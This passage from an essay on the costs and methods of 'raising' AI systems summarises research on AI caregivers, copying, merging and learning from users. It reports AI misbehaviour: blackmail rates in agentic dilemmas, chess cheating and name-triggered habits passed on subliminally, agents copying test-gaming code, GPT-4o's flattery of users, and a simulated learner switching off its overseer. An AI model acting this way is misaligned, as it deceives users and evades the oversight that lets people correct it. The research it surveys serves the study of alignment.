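| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to raise an AI, because the training text did not resemble the test. In the training text, a person faced a dilemma and the model only helped them think it through, but the model then behaved better when it had to act for itself. To produce this text, Claude wrote a user's problem, revised it, drafted an answer and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%.

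Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, which is closer to giving a child books. Many of the stories described how the character set boundaries or handled self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

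Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words. A person writing 500 words an hour would need 4,500 hours to produce them. At $25 per million tokens, the model's final text would cost $75, or a few hundred dollars including drafts. The expensive work was writing the constitution and trying out many versions of the data.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before this training, so the new text adjusted a character that was already largely formed. After the training, models still gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they may have learned to describe Claude's values without fully adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

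In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose starting much earlier, by having an existing language model rewrite the whole training corpus before the new model reads any of it. *Moby Dick* would begin with the new model saying that it is reading *Moby Dick* today, and facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. They expect a model's values to be harder to remove later if it learned them together with its skills, but they report no experiment.

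The cost of a rewrite depends on how much the learner has to read. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that modern language models train on around ten trillion words. At $30 per million tokens for reading and rewriting, that much text would cost about $400 million to rewrite, though a cheaper model could do it for less. They estimate that a child encounters between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, which would cost between $4,000 and $40,000 to rewrite. An AI that learned as efficiently as a child could therefore have all its training text carefully rewritten for less than one caregiver's annual salary.

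Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can trick today's models into misbehaving, but argue that these models could still write safe lessons in a closed setting, where nobody is trying to trick them. That seems too optimistic, because Claude Sonnet 4's 22% misconduct rate came from dilemmas that gave it a goal and an opportunity, without any trick to get around its safeguards.

Drechsler and Plump would add rules that a computer can check. Their *Formal Raising* ranks properties such as protecting life (priority 100) and truthfulness (priority 50). If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, their program chooses to lie, because protecting life ranks higher, and records that it broke the truthfulness rule. Developers could turn these choices into training examples, and would ask a human teacher whenever two actions tied. The proposal is so far only a short demonstration program,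 and nobody has trained a model with it. The program also has to be told whether a given sentence is a lie or a manipulation, which is often the hard part of a moral judgment.

### Talking with the learner

Conversation is closer to what caregivers do, and researchers have tried it mostly with "BabyLMs", small language models trained on no more words than a child might hear. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model trained on 100 million words talk with much larger ones. Its replies were poor at first. When asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied, "What's the matter?" The larger model then rewrote each reply to make it more coherent, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer the rewritten version. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent. Adjusting the larger model's language to the small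 model's level, as parents do with children, added little. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or lost track of the conversation.

AI-written conversation may be less useful than real conversation. Padovani and colleagues trained their model on children's actual replies to caregivers, which raised its score on recognizing a fitting reply from 64.3% to 68.4%. When a language model playing a child wrote the replies instead, the score rose only to 64.9%. The test also used real children's replies, which gave the model trained on real replies an advantage.

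The way a caregiver responds also matters. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) used transcripts of real families to build four reward models, each predicting one kind of caregiver response, and then trained small language models on each reward separately. Nobody could ethically do this experiment with children. Among models already trained on a million words, rewarding sentences whose structure a parent would reuse (such as "I eat", answered by "Mommy eats too") raised the estimated chance of a grammatical sentence by 7.7 percentage points. Rewarding sentences that would not make a parent ask "what?" raised it by 5.0 points. Rewarding sentences that would please a parent lowered it by 3.8 points, but made the models' utterances longer.

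None of the four improved the models' scores on standard grammar tests, so the models may have changed how they spoke without learning new rules. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI caregiver would need several kinds of response, because models learn different things from praise and from puzzled questions.

The learner's own abilities may matter more than the caregiver's. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) paired language models as students and teachers in four kinds of task. Results varied much more between students than between teachers. If the same holds for social learning, a better caregiver would do little for an AI with badly designed social instincts.

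### A mother and child in a tiny world

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI maternal instincts, so that it treats people as a mother treats her child. Balogh (2026) argues in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that the AI has to be the child first, and built a small simulation in which a "mother" network raises a "child" network. This experiment comes closest to raising an AI to care about others, but it is also the most artificial.

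In this world a few simulated people get thirsty. The child can bring water within two time steps or carry on with its own task, which pays a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned and has to be replaced first. The upbringing works like this:

1. The child proposes an action, and the mother judges whether it would harm anyone.
2. If it would, the mother ends the child's attempt, so the child earns nothing, and the simulation carries out the right action instead.
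3. The child learns to predict the mother's judgments, including judgments of actions it did not choose.
4. After the mother leaves, the child may only choose among actions that its learned judgment accepts. If none is acceptable, it takes the least harmful one.

The second step matters. When the mother only corrected the child's mistakes and the child kept its reward, the child never learned to help, because she did the work for it.

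In the main test, the mother left after the sixteenth update of the child's judgment. Balogh then moved the child from a world with two people to one with four and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the child kept helping and harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum. The child also learned to replace poisoned water without seeing anyone do it.

This differs greatly from a childhood. Balogh defined harm in advance, supplied a correct model of each action's effects, and reduced every situation to 27 types. The child never had to work out from a face or a tone of voice that someone was thirsty. A fixed rule also blocked harmful actions, so the child's good behavior did not depend on wanting to help.

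Balogh proves that if neither a learner's goals nor its training signals depend on what happens to other people, reversing every label of harm and benefit doesn't change its behavior. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. The simulation also shows that a child that can switch its mother off may do so. In one version of the simulated world, switching her off earned the child more reward whenever the reward for being thanked for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for the child's own task.

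### What an AI caregiver hour would cost

Suppose an AI caregiver and a learner exchange 150 words a minute, each contributing half. In an hour the caregiver writes 4,500 words, or 6,000 tokens. Writing them costs 15 cents at $25 per million tokens, and reading the learner's half costs 3 cents.

An AI caregiver's memory costs far more than its speech. If the caregiver speaks every 15 seconds, it replies 240 times an hour, and before each reply it has to process the conversation so far and its notes on the learner's history. With 50,000 tokens of notes, about the length of a short novel, it would read 13.4 million tokens an hour. Developers can reduce this cost by storing text between replies and reusing it. In the table, stored text is assumed to cost a tenth as much to read.

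| What the caregiver rereads before each reply | Price per hour | Price of 29,300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation, stored | $0.90 | $26,000 |
| The conversation and 50,000 tokens of notes, stored | $6.90 | $202,000 |
| The conversation and the notes, at full price | $67 | $2.0 million |

At $6.90 an hour, the AI costs less than a third as much as a childcare worker with benefits. The price could be much higher if the caregiver had to watch video or control a robot body, or much lower because a parent does not talk through every hour of supervisory care. At this pace, the caregiver would say 132 million words in 29,300 hours, which is already within the range that Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate a child hears from everyone by age 13.

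The greater benefit is speed. Suppose the caregiver takes one second per reply, half to process the text and half to produce 25 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Its 240 replies in an hour of conversation would then take four minutes. A learner that ran 1,000 times faster than a human would need only a couple of seconds for its own side, so the whole conversation would take just over four minutes.

| Hours of live interaction | With people, around the clock | With an AI caregiver |
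|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 208 days | 14 days |
| 12,200 | 508 days | 34 days |
| 29,300 | 3 years and 4 months | 81 days |

With AI caregivers, twenty consecutive upbringings of 5,000 live hours each would take about a year instead of more than eleven. The project would be limited by the speed of the caregiver's hardware, which a developer can improve, rather than by the pace of human conversation.

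### Where the caregiver's values come from

An AI caregiver's values come from its own training. Aydin and colleagues say that their rewritten corpus would teach whatever values the older model picked up in its alignment training. If people trained that model with RLHF, the new one would inherit the preferences of annotators who compared answers for a few minutes at a time. If another AI trained it, that AI's values also came from training, and the chain eventually leads back to people. The quality of the upbringing depends on how those people did the training.

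Some philosophers would say that this misunderstands what values are. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which draws on Gopnik's work on caregiving, holds that people create values through care, by finding out what matters to one another. On this view, nobody could write down a full set of values for an AI caregiver in advance, because some of what a parent teaches develops only within the relationship. The argument is weaker against a caregiver that learns from its own dealings with people, but those dealings would also take human time.

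Either way, people put their effort into building and checking the caregiver instead of raising the learner. Checking for rare faults takes much longer than checking for common ones. If a fraction *p* of the caregiver's replies are harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* random samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 3,000 samples contain no harmful replies, a checker can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. Reading them at a minute each takes 50 hours. But a caregiver that replies 240 times an hour for 29,300 hours gives about 7 million replies, so up to 7,000 could still be harmful. Lowering that limit to 700 with the same confidence would take 30,000 clean samples and 500 hours of reading.

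Sampling also assumes that the checker recognizes a harmful reply on reading it. That isn't always true of what one model learns from another.

### Traits that pass between models unseen

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then tended to name the owl as its favorite animal.

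Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that models can pass on worse habits than a fondness for owls in the same way. They altered a model so that it cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. Numbers from unaltered models had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher model answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers picked up the habit, including its dependence on the name, in 23.5% of cases.

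No checker who read those numbers would have noticed anything wrong. If an AI caregiver's conversation worked the same way, people reading the transcripts would catch only part of what it taught.

How likely that is depends on the learner. When Dubiński and colleagues used a student from a different model family, skill at counting letters did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between two families, OLMo and Qwen. A brain-like AI would differ from a language model far more than those two families differ from each other, so a language model could probably raise it without this kind of leakage. The danger would return if an AI that had finished its upbringing then raised a close copy of itself.

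The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a low-cost training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model that learned to favor wolves named them in about 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions.

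Dubiński and colleagues published later but also used LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. In the chess experiment, the student also received the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which a learner would not get in conversation. With plain text, the French habit still spread, but it took 50 times as much data (4.5 million lists) and reached only 17% at best. An upbringing with 7 million replies would contain more examples, but the comparison is loose because a reply in conversation is not a list of numbers.

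*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found that a student model sometimes acquired a different preference more strongly than the one its teacher had. A developer therefore can't assume that a caregiver with good values will produce a learner with the same values, and has to test the learner as well.

### Learning from bad examples

Children also copy what they see others get away with, as do current AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions and writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

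Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Disapproval did not stop agents from copying cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats still showed a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it.

A learner would see how its AI caregiver solves problems and hear what it says about them. A caregiver that explained honesty well but once took a shortcut might teach the learner to take shortcuts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with no examples in view (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none).

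But these agents' weights stayed fixed, so the habit lasted only as long as the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first one, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents with no exposure. A learner that kept updating its weights might keep the habit much longer. The agents were also teammates, and nobody has tested whether a learner would copy a caregiver more readily than a teammate.

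Not every model is susceptible either. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Honest warnings reduced cheating in other models. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A developer might therefore give the learner several caregivers that criticize one another's conduct, as long as they don't all share the same fault.

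### How few human hours might be enough

The strongest argument for AI caregivers is that people would need to get only one caregiver right, and a small amount of careful human work would then shape the whole childhood, provided the caregiver passed on what experts had taught it. Suppose experts spent 2,000 hours on its principles and tests, and then 500 hours reading samples from each upbringing. For one upbringing, that is less than a tenth of the 29,300 hours in the central estimate. At $90 an hour, the experts' 2,500 hours would cost $225,000, and the AI caregiver's own hours would add about $200,000.

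*Teaching Claude Why* gives this idea some support, because a document written by people, with AI-written lessons based on it, changed how a model behaved in situations the lessons did not describe. But if each generation of AI raised the next, small losses would compound. If each generation kept 99% of what mattered, about 90% would remain after ten generations, whereas only 35% would remain if each kept 90%. Even a perfectly faithful caregiver would pass on its mistakes.

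Balogh tested that problem by giving the mother a rule that was too strict in one place and overlooked a harm in another. A child that only kept her judgments inherited both faults, while a child that continued learning from what happened to the people it served corrected both. A third child learned from those outcomes and from its own reward. It dropped the needless strictness, but in four of five runs it exploited the harm the mother had overlooked.

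In that simulation, a reliable view of how people fared made up for an imperfect upbringing. The child's judgment stayed sound even when Balogh mixed in a voice that always said everything was fine, as long as that voice had less than 37.5% of the weight. Outside a simulation, finding out how people really fare means observing them or asking them, often some time later. This also takes human hours that an AI caregiver can't fully replace.

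The 2,000 hours for building the caregiver are a guess, and the total depends heavily on them. If fifty people worked on it for a full year, building it would take 90,000 hours, about as many as three upbringings by humans. Each upbringing would also need 500 hours of checking, so the developer would not save human time until it raised its fourth AI.

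## Reusing human time across copies

People could also raise the AI themselves and get more from each hour they spend. A developer that paid specialists $2.64 million to raise one AI and then made a million copies would spend $2.64 per copy, although raising the first AI would still take more than three years. If a hundred copies talked to different people at once and merged what they learned, the 29,300 hours might fit into 17 days, at a somewhat higher cost. ChatGPT's users probably spend thousands of times that many hours with it every week, without being paid. A recording of family life costs almost nothing to replay, and an AI could watch it at high speed. But each of these methods changes the contact between the AI and the people it learns from, and some lessons depend on that contact.

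### Copying an AI after its upbringing

If a developer makes *n* copies of an AI it has raised, the cost of the upbringing per copy is 1/*n* of the total. At $90 an hour, the central estimate is $2,640 per copy for a thousand copies and $2.64 per copy for a million. A developer could also raise twenty AIs, copy the best and discard the rest. The $52.7 million in wages would come to $53 per copy across a million copies. Testing costs less per copy too, because testers need to examine only one AI. A $10 million test program would cost $10 per copy for a million copies.

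Copying does not reduce the elapsed time. If all 29,300 hours are live, the developer waits three years and four months before it has anything to copy.

Every copy also starts with the same faults. Suppose one upbringing in twenty produces an AI that lies under pressure, and tests miss it. Among a thousand AIs raised separately, about 50 would be liars, and the other 950 might notice and report them. A thousand copies of one AI would have the same expected number of liars, but with a 95% chance that none lies and a 5% chance that all do. A developer could reduce this risk by having separate teams raise ten AIs and making 100,000 copies of each, for about $26 per copy. A mistake in one upbringing would then affect a tenth of the copies, though a mistake in the social instincts would still affect them all.

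The copies would not stay identical. A copy that spent a year in a hospital would pick up different habits from one that spent it at a trading firm, and the original tests would become less and less reliable as evidence about either. All the copies would also remember the same caregivers, and five people could keep in touch with one AI they raised but not with a million copies of it.

### Merging what many copies learn

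Byrnes suggests a way to shorten the upbringing itself. Ten copies of the AI could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the programmers could then merge the copies' synapse changes into one AI. He thinks the merged AI might learn nearly as much as it would from ten conversations in a row, especially if the conversations were about different topics.

The earlier calculation, which allowed for only one conversation at a time, needs two more terms:

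time for live interaction = live hours ÷ (streams × retention)

Streams are conversations held at the same time, and retention is the fraction of the learning that survives merging. With 100 streams and 70% retention, 29,300 hours of conversation would take 29,300 ÷ 70 = 419 hours, or about 17 days around the clock. At a speedup of 1,000, the AI would need another two and a half days for the rest of its ten years of experience.

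This saves calendar time but takes more labor, because every conversation still needs a person and caregivers have to make up for the 30% that merging loses. The developer would pay for about 41,900 caregiver hours instead of 29,300, which at $90 an hour raises the cost from $2.6 million to $3.8 million.

### Whether merging would work

AI systems already learn from many experiences at once during training. Many processors run identical copies of a network on different examples. Each calculates how the weights should change, and the system averages these changes before the next round. A comment on *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of players ran at once, each at a moderate pace of about 0.05 seconds per turn. The comment also cites an image-recognition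 network that needed 117,000 updates in a row when each used a small batch of images, but only 3,000 when each used the whole collection. With unlimited hardware, that would make training 39 times faster.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which programmers make ten copies of an AI with something like an eight-year-old's brain. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a television show about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the programmers could then combine the copies into one AI that was no worse off than if it had done all ten activities in sequence. He imagined that a machine-learning engineer would say the answer was obviously yes, and that a biologist would object that brains did not evolve to do this. The commenter pointed out that animals can't split and merge, so evolution would not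 have produced the ability even if the brain's learning method allowed it. That seems right, and it leaves the question open. Byrnes placed himself between the engineer and the biologist. He expected some benefit if the copies merged often, but did not know whether 30 years of experience would shrink to fifteen years, five or two.

AlphaZero's players stayed similar because the system kept combining what they learned. Copies that spent an hour with different people would diverge more. The closest evidence comes from model merging, in which developers train copies of one language model in different subjects and then combine their parameters (adjustable weights). For *Command A* (2025), a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, a simple weighted average of the copies' parameters lowered scores by only 1.8% on average, with the largest drop in coding.

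A 1.8% drop in score can mean a model has lost much more than 1.8% of what specialist training added, because it could already do much of the work before it specialized. Suppose specialist training raises a score from 60 to 70 and merging lowers it by 1.8%, to 68.7. The model has lost 13% of what the training added, so its retention is 87%, not 98.2%.

Adding more specialists brings diminishing returns. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), merging six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement from merging nine. With nine specialists, the average prediction error was 42% lower at 32 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, but some of that difference must come from size alone, since larger models predict text better even without merging. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) proves mathematically that merging has an upper limit, because the copies share a limited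 space of useful changes to the weights. Each additional model fills less of that space, and beyond a certain number the gains are insignificant. If conversations behave the same way, retention will fall as streams are added, and 100 streams may teach an AI little more than 50.

These experiments merged models trained on separate subjects. Copies in an upbringing would all be learning how to get along with people, and their lessons might conflict. One copy might learn from one person that teasing is affectionate, while another learns from someone else that it hurts. A good merge would produce an AI that can tell which people enjoy teasing, rather than one that teases everyone a little.

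The copies would also merge far more often. An AI that merged every hour for 17 days would do so 419 times. If each merge erased 0.1% of what it already knew, it would keep only 66% of its earliest lessons unless it relearned them.

### Lessons that depend on order or on one person

Some lessons have to come in order, as in Byrnes's example of people learning multiplication before exponentiation. Similarly, to learn what an apology can repair, the AI has to offend someone, see how they react, apologize and find out later whether they trust it again. A hundred copies could go through such quarrels at once, but each quarrel would still take just as long.

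Even a small share of such lessons limits how much parallel streams can help. The table compares upbringings in which all 29,300 hours can happen in parallel and upbringings in which a tenth of them, 2,930 hours, must happen one after another. The retention rates are assumptions.

| Streams | Retention | Wages at $90 an hour, all in parallel | Time, all in parallel | Time, one-tenth in sequence |
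|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $2.6 million | 1,221 days | 1,221 days |
| 10 | 90% | $2.9 million | 136 days | 244 days |
| 100 | 70% | $3.8 million | 17 days | 138 days |
| 1,000 | 50% | $5.3 million | 2 days | 124 days |

In the last column, going from 100 streams to 1,000 saves only two weeks. The 2,930 hours that must run in sequence take 122 days, so no number of streams can make the upbringing shorter than that.

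A lasting relationship is harder still to fit into 17 days. Keeping 100 conversations going around the clock takes 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Each would spend about 140 hours with the AI, roughly 0.3% of its human contact. A caregiver who went home for sixteen hours would return to an AI that had spent 1,600 hours with other people. Even Mbendjele children have far fewer than 300 caregivers, and they see the same ones every day.

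Lessons that don't depend on being taught in order or by a particular person would lose less. An AI could learn in parallel how people in different places greet strangers, what embarrasses them, or how they show that they want to end a conversation.

### Learning from ordinary users

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). If each of them used it for ten minutes a week, they would spend a total of 200 million hours a week on it, about 6,800 times the central estimate for a childhood. The ten minutes are an assumption, but even one minute each would add up to about 680 childhoods a week.

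Until recently developers had no good way to learn from this time, because most users never rate an answer. But users do react to answers in their messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

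*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on such reactions without a reward model. For example, a user might ask for a yes or a no and complain when the model adds a sentence of explanation.

1. The program gives the model the original question again, this time together with the complaint.
2. It calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old answer.
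3. For each token, it computes log(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it). If the complaint lowers the probability of the first token of the explanation from 50% to 5%, the result is −2.3.
4. It adjusts the model so that tokens with negative values become less likely and tokens with positive values become more likely.

The model learns almost nothing from an unrelated next message, such as a sum to work out after a request for an email, because the message barely changes the probabilities.

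The gains were modest. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the win rate reached only 50.7%, and the model became slightly worse at difficult coding and mathematics problems.

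Jin and colleagues got larger gains by having a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers to address the user's complaint, then training it to prefer the new versions. They also gave the model a summary of what each user seemed to like. An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and the model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 54.9%. Ten people each judged 50 answers, and they preferred the trained model to the original model 72.6% of the time.

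That result depended on throwing out poor data. The gain on the test of real users' requests was 23.4 percentage points with a filter and 2.5 without one. Users sometimes give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier requests. The filter was itself a reward model, so the method still relied on earlier alignment feedback. However, developers have enough data to filter strictly. The collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations, and the same share of 200 million hours a week would be 6 million hours, or about 200 childhoods.

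Jin and colleagues also found that training data from 1,268 users produced a better model than an equal amount from only ten. An upbringing is more like the second case, since a few people supply most of a child's care. But the test measured how well the model served a variety of users, which favored experience with many people. It did not measure what a learner might gain from knowing one person well.

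### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, showed what can go wrong when a model learns from its users' approval. The updated model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

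The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. It changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

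This episode also shows how many people one fault can affect when they all use the same AI. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of what happened, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The newer training methods do not remove this danger. Kleine Buening and colleagues had an AI play a user who preferred short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers suited that user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 250 exchanges, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. That is useful in a writing assistant, but a successful upbringing should leave a child honest even around people who prefer lies. They acknowledge that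 the method alone can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that tells the model how to use the feedback, but someone would again have to write those principles.

### Why a user is not in a caregiver's position

Caregivers often do things the child dislikes. A father who refuses his son a fourth biscuit puts up with a tantrum because he cares about the boy's health and will be there the next day. A user who asks ChatGPT whether to send an angry email to their boss wants help with the email. If the reply advises waiting until morning, the user may give it a thumbs-down, and information about whether they kept their job will probably never reach the model. The user has done nothing wrong, because they came for help and never agreed to act as a caregiver.

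The roles are also reversed, because a caregiver attends to the child's needs, whereas an AI assistant, though in the child's place, attends to the user's. Users therefore mostly comment on the service. Among the preferences Jin and colleagues examined, the most frequently mentioned were for more or less expertise, detail, formality and structure. A model can learn from this how to please many kinds of people, which is a social skill, but it gets little practice at wanting something for itself and giving it up for someone else.

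A child can also learn from mistakes that usually do little harm, as when a toddler bites someone and finds out that biting hurts. An AI that was still learning not to manipulate people could do serious damage if it practiced on the public, and it would be useless as an assistant anyway. So users can contribute their time only after the most formative part of the AI's upbringing is over.

The total can be huge without anyone knowing the AI well. A user who talked to it for ten minutes a week would spend 87 hours with it over ten years. Some people talk to an AI for hours every day, and an AI that remembered them could form something closer to a relationship with them. But a developer that trained one model on everyone's conversations would combine those users' influence with that of a billion others.

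Users can still teach an AI things that hired caregivers can't, because users have real problems, differ from one another far more than any staff would, and aren't paid to be patient. A developer could also ask some users a month later how the advice turned out, which would bring their feedback closer to a parent's longer view. If one user in a thousand spent five minutes a month answering, the developer would collect 100,000 hours of answers each month.

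### Learning by watching

Recordings let a developer reuse human time without making copies of the AI. People have already filmed a great deal of ordinary life, and an AI that ran 1,000 times faster than a human could watch 29,300 hours of it in just over a day. The developer could use the same recordings for a second attempt at the upbringing, or for a new AI design six months later.

If the films already available were unsuitable, the developer could make better ones. Recording one child for twelve hours a day from birth to age ten would produce 43,800 hours of video but take ten years. Filming ten families at once, with one child at each age from birth to nine, would produce the same amount in one year, although no child would appear for more than a year.

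Byrnes expects an AI to learn more from watching people than from interacting with them, and he considers watching active. Viewers can choose what to pay attention to, guess what someone will do next, and later practice what they saw. An AI could practice at full speed because no person would need to take part.

His confidence in watching rests partly on the work of the anthropologist David Lancy, who argues in the book chapter *Teaching* that teaching in the modern sense has been very rare across history and cultures, and that children don't seem to need it to acquire their culture. They learn by watching, imitating, playing and helping. *Social learning among Congo Basin hunter–gatherers* (Hewlett, Fouts and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar view in earlier research, that hunter-gatherer children learn mainly from their parents and that teaching is rare.

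Anthropologists disagree about how rare teaching is, partly because they define it differently. Some count only explanations and demonstrations, while others also count letting a child stand close enough to watch, giving it an easier version of a task, or showing approval and disapproval. Kline (2013) observed young children in Fijian villages and found that people, especially close relatives, did teach them, usually in ways that took little effort. A caregiver who frowns at the right moment may spend only a second on it, but has to be there and paying attention.

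Lancy's evidence also fits practical skills better than values. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Lancy says that when adults teach directly, they mostly do it to control a child's behavior, not to pass on survival skills. Byrnes doubts that this has much to do with how the adults want the child to behave when it grows up. But telling a child to stop hitting its sister controls its behavior and also teaches it a moral rule. If adults save direct teaching for such moments, children may not reliably learn those lessons by watching.

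Another difficulty is whom the AI would imitate. Byrnes argues that people tend to copy those they like or admire and may deliberately act unlike those they dislike. He suggests that programmers, unlike parents, could choose whom the AI admires by labeling the people in the videos as admirable or not and adjusting its feelings about them accordingly. If labeling took one minute for every ten minutes of film, 43,800 hours of film would take 4,380 hours to label and cost $394,000 at $90 an hour. Every later upbringing could use the same labels. Byrnes offers the idea as speculation, and it would give the labelers a lot of power, since a mistaken label could make the AI admire a charming bully.

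### What a recording cannot supply

People in a recording can't react to the viewer. An AI could watch a thousand children apologize without finding out how anyone responds to its own apology. If it concluded that the children apologized only to avoid punishment, nobody in the video would correct it, and the programmers might not notice for years.

Byrnes's own theory points to a more basic problem. Sympathy Reward might work with a recording, since people cry at films. But Approval Reward depends on what someone thinks of the learner, and no one in the recording has met the AI. The AI might be able to imagine those people's approval, as people imagine what a dead grandparent would say, but people learn to do that from grandparents they knew. Children who learn by watching are also usually watching people who feed them, carry them and respond when they cry.

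A developer could therefore use recordings for most of the learning and live interaction for what the recordings leave out. Suppose an AI needed 2,000 live hours, including 500 in sequence with the same few people. The developer could spread the other 1,500 over 20 streams, with 80% retention. The live part would take 25 days, and the whole upbringing about four weeks at a speedup of 1,000. The 2,375 caregiver hours required would cost $214,000 at $90 an hour. Nobody knows whether 500 hours with the same people would be enough. A child with two parents at home gets that much active care from them in its first four months.

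## Whether a substitute defeats the purpose of a human upbringing

AI caregivers, copies, merged conversations and recordings all save human time by taking people out of part of the upbringing. If a developer wanted an upbringing because people took part in it, these methods may save the money and lose the benefit. The objection goes like this:

1. A developer wants a human upbringing because it performs some function.
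2. Only human caregivers can perform that function.
3. A substitute removes the human caregivers.
4. Therefore the substitute can't perform the function.

The reasoning is valid, but the second premise is too general, because an upbringing has several functions that need people to different degrees. It passes on norms, gives social instincts real people to respond to, builds a relationship in which both sides have something at stake, and lets people trust the learner with more as it proves reliable. A child can learn from a book that people queue for a bus, but can't form a friendship with one. The third premise is also often too strong. Copying an AI doesn't remove people from the original upbringing, and a developer can combine recordings or AI caregivers with some hours of live human contact.

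### Chiang's case against shortcuts

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), a work of fiction, presents one of the fullest cases for the second premise. It describes "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from the people who look after them. A new digient runs at high speed while it learns to see and move, getting through its first few months of experience in about a week. Its makers then slow it to human speed so that people can teach it to talk and get along with others. Trainers in different time zones take turns, so the lessons run day and night.

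Characters in the story try several shortcuts. Researchers leave copies of literate digients on islands full of books and teaching software, and run them at high speed. The digients keep up their lessons for a while out of habit, then gradually lose their skills. A company designs other digients that can learn from software with little human contact. These do better on mathematics tests but are obsessive, and one popular model talks about almost nothing except the puzzles it wants to solve.

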